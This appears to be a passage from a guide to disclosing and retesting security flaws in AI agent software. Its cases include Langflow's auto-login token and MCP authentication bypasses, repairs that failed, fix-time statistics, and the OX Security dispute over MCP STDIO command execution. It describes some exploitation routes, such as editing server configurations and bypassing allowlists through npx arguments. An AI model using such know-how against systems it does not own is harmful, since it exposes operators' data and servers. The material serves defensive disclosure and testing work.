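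The order of these steps can matter. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents. A login endpoint gave any caller on the network an administrator's token valid for 365 days. Updating Langflow can change the tokens the endpoint issues from then on, but a token an attacker collected the day before the update may keep working for almost a year.

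SentinelOne, a security company, therefore recommends ending all administrator sessions and replacing the keys that sign tokens. It also recommends switching off automatic login. IBM listed no workaround, although it described the endpoint as issuing these tokens when automatic login was on. Administrators should close the endpoint before revoking sessions or keys, because an attacker who loses one token could otherwise request another.

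The last step is to replace the secrets that the server held for other systems. After a later set of Langflow flaws, Cornelißen (2026) advised in *Langflow* that anyone whose server had been open to the internet should treat its stored database and model-provider keys as stolen. For the invoice plugin, the secrets to replace would include its credentials for the accounting service.

### How long users wait for a repair

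In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu studied 50 security advisories from open-source LLM software. They searched GitHub for applications that depend on a language model and have over 1,000 stars, then agreed on a list of 89. They added three frameworks that such applications use to run models: llama.cpp, vLLM and sagemaker-python-sdk. The 50 advisories were all that these projects had published on GitHub by June 2025.

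| | Applications | Frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisories | 21, from 10 projects | 29, from 3 projects |
| Average time to fix | 234 days | 504 days |
| Median time to fix | 41 days | 398.5 days |
| Longest time to fix | 819 days | 2,340 days |
| Most common flaws | SSRF (6), hostile scripts stored in pages (5) | Denial of service (10), remote code execution (7) |
| Components typically at fault | Web requests, page display, access checks | Memory handling, loading of model files and other data |

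These times run from the release of the vulnerable version to the release of the fixed one, so they don't measure how quickly maintainers respond to a report. A maintainer who fixes a three-year-old flaw within a day of hearing about it is recorded as taking three years. Shi and colleagues counted from the first public report, so their 37-day average for MCP servers isn't comparable with these times.

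For 19 of the 46 repaired flaws, the advisory gave no first affected version, so the researchers assumed the flaw had existed since the project began. This assumption can only lengthen the result. The 2,340-day case must come from sagemaker-python-sdk, because the other two frameworks first appeared in 2023. Without that case, the frameworks' average would fall from 504 days to about 438.

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues compare their averages with 40 days for ordinary open-source projects and conclude that LLM projects are slower. But they also cite averages of about two years for Chromium and seven years for OpenSSL, and the LLM projects don't look slow beside those. The Chromium and OpenSSL figures are probably the fairer comparison, because they come from the earlier study that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues name as a precedent for their own method.

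The paper reports four flaws as unrepaired, all of high or critical severity, but its text and tables are inconsistent about which ones. The text includes an access flaw in the application anything-llm that a table marks as patched, and omits a flaw in ChuanhuChatGPT that the same table marks as unpatched. The researchers acknowledge that maintainers may have repaired some of the four without announcing it.

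The other 79 applications contributed no advisories. Some may have had no serious flaws, while others may not publish advisories, so a project like vLLM, which has 18, could just be more open about its flaws than other projects. The study also covers only open-source software, whose users have to install each repair themselves. The operator of a hosted service can repair it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT within about 14 hours of Hacktron's report.

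### When nobody answers

Tenable's *Never Trust User Inputs* describes vulnerability reports that never led to a repair. Tenable's researchers found previously unknown flaws in several AI projects that were very popular on GitHub. Despite many attempts at coordinated disclosure, some maintainers took unreasonably long to reply and others never did. Tenable blames an ecosystem that puts fast delivery ahead of security. The company, which sells scanners for this kind of software, doesn't say how many maintainers it contacted or how many replied promptly, so its account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

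A reporter who gets no answer should try another private route, such as GitHub's private reporting form or an address on a maintainer's website. If that also fails, the reporter can publicly ask for a security contact without describing the flaw. The reporter should keep a dated record of each attempt.

Someone else may be able to protect users in the meantime. If a plugin developer does not respond, the platform operator can disable the plugin. If a library's maintainer does not respond, the companies that build on the library can restrict how they use it.

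The next step is to contact a national coordination centre, such as JPCERT/CC in Japan or the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. In the United States, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does similar work. A centre may know a contact that the reporter couldn't find. It can also pass the report on, coordinate several affected companies and publish a warning, but it usually can't force a volunteer to write a repair. The reporter should send it the full report and a record of the attempts to make contact, immediately if attackers are already using the flaw.

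### The Langflow login that needed a second repair

A flaw can remain after the maintainer replies and publishes a new release. Tenable's researchers bypassed an earlier fix for an SSRF flaw in the NextChat application, and Langflow had similar problems twice in 2026. Langflow can offer users' workflows as MCP tools, so some of its flaws resemble those of a plugin server.

| IBM's bulletin, 2026 | Flaw | Version IBM recommended |
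| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 June | One MCP route let strangers run other users' tools | 1.10.0 |
| 2 July | Automatic login gave strangers a 365-day administrator's token | 1.10.1 |
| 21 August | The MCP login check left out the default setting | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October | Automatic login still gave strangers an administrator's session | 1.13.0 |

IBM attributed the October login flaw to "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Trent (2026) explains in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* that the earlier repairs shortened the token's life but still let a caller without credentials get one.

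The July bulletin had described both problems. A test run after the first repair would have passed if it checked only the token's expiry date, but failed if it checked whether a stranger received any token at all. An administrator who followed IBM's advice on 2 July and installed 1.10.1 remained exposed for 112 days, until 1.13.0 came out on 22 October.

It is unclear whether switching off automatic login protects a server from the October flaw. The Hacker News notes that IBM doesn't address this. A public module for Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attack tools, connects to Langflow's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the tools available there. Its author tested it with automatic login switched on.

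The August flaw had a different cause. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* explains that the code had a set of login modes for which callers needed an API key, and that this set omitted `none`, the default. With an optional component called MCP Composer switched on, Langflow treated a caller without a key as its most powerful user. IBM called this "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation". In simplified form, the mistake and a safer version might look like this:

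```python
# Unsafe: any mode missing from the list needs no key
if mode in {"apikey", "oauth"}:
    require_key()

# Safer: only an explicitly public project needs no key
if mode != "public":
    require_key()
```

The safer version still requires a key if someone adds a new mode and forgets to update the check.

### What a retest has to cover

The Langflow cases suggest that a retest needs four parts. The table applies them to a repair of the invoice plugin after `search_invoices` let company A read company B's invoice 2002.

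| Part | Why it matters | Test for the invoice plugin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original case | It shows that the repair is running on the live system | A asks for invoice 2002 |
| Close variants | A repair may cover only the input in the report | A searches by date instead of number, uses a read-only token, and repeats a search that B has just run |
| Other routes to the same operation | The new check may protect only one of several routes | A calls `send_invoice` and `fetch_attachment` for B's records, uses the "Resend" button, and tries any old server address |
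| Normal use | A server that refuses every request passes the other three parts | A finds invoice 1001, B finds invoice 2002, and existing customers can still log in |

The tester should first run the original test case on a copy of the unrepaired version. If the flaw doesn't appear there, a clean result on the repaired version doesn't show that the repair worked.

Other routes to the protected operation are easy to overlook because they may have been written years apart. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* (2026) describes two ways to connect to the same Langflow project over MCP, only one of which checked the caller properly. In two more examples from the August bulletin, old endpoints for running workflows still worked but lacked the newer endpoint's ownership check, and the code that connected to model providers skipped the SSRF check that Langflow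 applied to other connections. Searching the code for every function that performs the protected operation is a good way to find such routes.

Tests of normal use should include upgrading an existing installation. Langflow 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default, so people who had never set a password could lock themselves out if they upgraded without first preparing their accounts. The Langflow documentation warns that deleting and reinstalling the program to regain access can destroy their workflows. A tester who starts only with fresh installations would miss the lockout.

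Intermittent faults need more trials after the repair than before it. Suppose OpenAI's repair reduces the mixed-up token fault to a rate of 1%. The 42 attempts suggested in the report would then miss it about 66% of the time. The developer would need about 300 clean pairs, as in the marker test. The retest should also include variants, such as a token that expires during the call, and other routes, such as ChatGPT's mobile app.

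Once the retest passes, the developer should add its cases to the tests run before each release, so that a later change can't bring the flaw back unnoticed.

### A flaw or the intended design

Maintainers sometimes accept that a reported behaviour exists but don't consider it a flaw. In one of the four unrepaired cases in Gomez-Rangel and colleagues' study, vLLM's maintainers declined to release a patch because an attacker could trigger the behaviour only in an uncommon set-up or a retired version.

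A larger dispute of this kind concerns MCP itself. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, from April 2026, is about STDIO, the method by which a client starts an MCP server on its own machine. The client runs a command from its configuration and then exchanges messages with the program through its standard input and output:

```json
{ "command": "python", "args": ["invoice_server.py"] }
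```

Anyone who can change this configuration can make the client run a different command. OX Security reports running commands on six live platforms this way. Its table lists ten affected products, three of which had patches at the time. The table has ten CVE entries, but two products share the same CVE number.

OX Security blames the official MCP libraries, which run whatever command they receive. It wants Anthropic to restrict them to commands on an approved list or in a fixed manifest, which would protect every product built on them. OX Security says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change it, arguing that STDIO's way of running commands is a secure default and that developers are responsible for sanitising the input. OX Security quotes only the word "expected" and paraphrases the rest of Anthropic's response.

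Anthropic's argument is convincing when the person who writes the configuration also owns the computer, because that person can already run any command on it. The argument is weaker when an application lets strangers or low-privileged users fill in the command field on a shared server. Those users can then run commands they should not be able to run, which is a flaw in the application whatever the library's designers intended.

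IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* (31 July 2026) lists improper validation of the command field as a flaw in Langflow, with a severity of 8.8. IBM repaired it in Langflow itself. This supports Anthropic's view that application developers can and should check the input. But it also supports OX Security's point that competent teams get this wrong, as they did with the SSRF flaw that five organisations fixed.

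OX Security's own table shows a weakness in its preferred remedy. One of the ten products, Upsonic, already had a list of approved commands, but attackers could bypass it through the arguments of npm and npx, which download and run other code. IBM's July bulletin also reports an incomplete list of forbidden inputs and an incomplete filter for the arguments of Docker, which runs programs in containers. A fixed manifest that also covers arguments would be harder to bypass, but it would make it harder for users to add their own servers.

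OX Security's claim of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances also needs caution. An attacker can't use this pattern against a server whose configuration no outsider can edit, and OX Security doesn't show how many of the 200,000 accept outside input. The company also has a commercial interest, since the same page advertises product features that detect the pattern.

A developer needs to know whether text from a user, a model or another company can reach the command or its arguments. A tester can check this on a staging system with the marker file from the command injection test. If the file appears, the developer should repair the application without waiting for the dispute to end.

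### CVE numbers and hosted platforms

A CVE identifier gives a flaw a common name, which companies can use to check whether they run an affected version. The organisation responsible for the product usually assigns it. According to Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), IBM reserved an identifier for the July login flaw on 20 May, and the record became public on 17 July. IBM had published its own bulletin on 2 July, so an administrator who watched only the CVE catalogue would have learned of the flaw 15 days after the bulletin.

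CVE descriptions can also be wrong. IBM's *Unauthenticated Flow Execution via Webhook Endpoint in Langflow OSS* (2026) is about an endpoint that lets strangers run a user's workflow. But the CVE description in the same bulletin is about an MCP route and matches that of another flaw, CVE-2026-7663, word for word. Someone searching CVE descriptions for the webhook flaw could easily miss it.

A flaw in a hosted platform may not get a CVE identifier. ChatGPT's users don't choose a version and can't install a patch, so an identifier would not help them update. The CVE catalogue can include flaws in hosted services, but the operator usually decides whether to request an identifier. Studies that count CVE records, such as those by Shi and He and their colleagues, will therefore miss many platform flaws.

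A public record would still be useful after such a repair. Companies could check whether they used the service while it was vulnerable, and plugin developers would know to replace tokens that the platform might have exposed. The same applies to the invoice plugin, whose server is also hosted. Its customers may never see a CVE number for a flaw in `fetch_attachment`, so the developer should notify them directly.

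### When to publish

Users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves, but publishing it also informs attackers. Researchers often give the maintainer a deadline, after which they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, helped make 90 days a common choice, and the CERT Coordination Center has traditionally used 45. A deadline prevents a maintainer from hiding a flaw from users indefinitely, though a short one can force a hurried repair like those that Langflow had to redo.

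Langflow also shows what can happen when a flaw is published without a patch. On 12 January 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Langflow* (2026) listed CVE-2026-0768, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands. A month later the page still showed no patch. Attackers were using the flaw by 1 September (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*). Publication may not have caused the attacks, because attackers could have found the flaw independently. Administrators who read the January notice could at least take their servers off the public internet.

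Early publication is most justified when users can act on the information or attacks have already begun. In the mixed-up token case, customers could protect themselves only by disconnecting the plugin, while an attacker would learn to send many simultaneous requests. It makes sense to wait for OpenAI's repair if the company is making progress and no real customer's data has leaked. If data has leaked, the affected customers need to be told immediately, even if the technical details stay private.

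The developer can propose a publication date in the report, as a plan rather than a condition, if the bounty programme's confidentiality rule allows it. Ninety days would be a reasonable start, and the developer can extend the deadline if OpenAI has a tested repair and needs another week or two to release it. When a flaw affects several organisations, the reporter can wait for the slowest, as Salt Labs did, publishing its ChatGPT findings 247 days after its first report to OpenAI.

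Users who install the software themselves also need time to update before the full technical details are published. IBM published its October bulletin six days after Langflow 1.13.0 came out, and the Metasploit module was public by 2 November, five days after the bulletin. The notice has to name the exact version that fixes the flaws, because Langflow 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still had them.

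A notice from the invoice plugin's developer to its customers could be short. It should give the dates when the flaw could be exploited, the kind of data at risk, what the logs show about actual misuse, and anything the customer has to do, such as reconnecting the plugin to get a new token. If the logs don't go back far enough to rule out misuse, the developer should say so.
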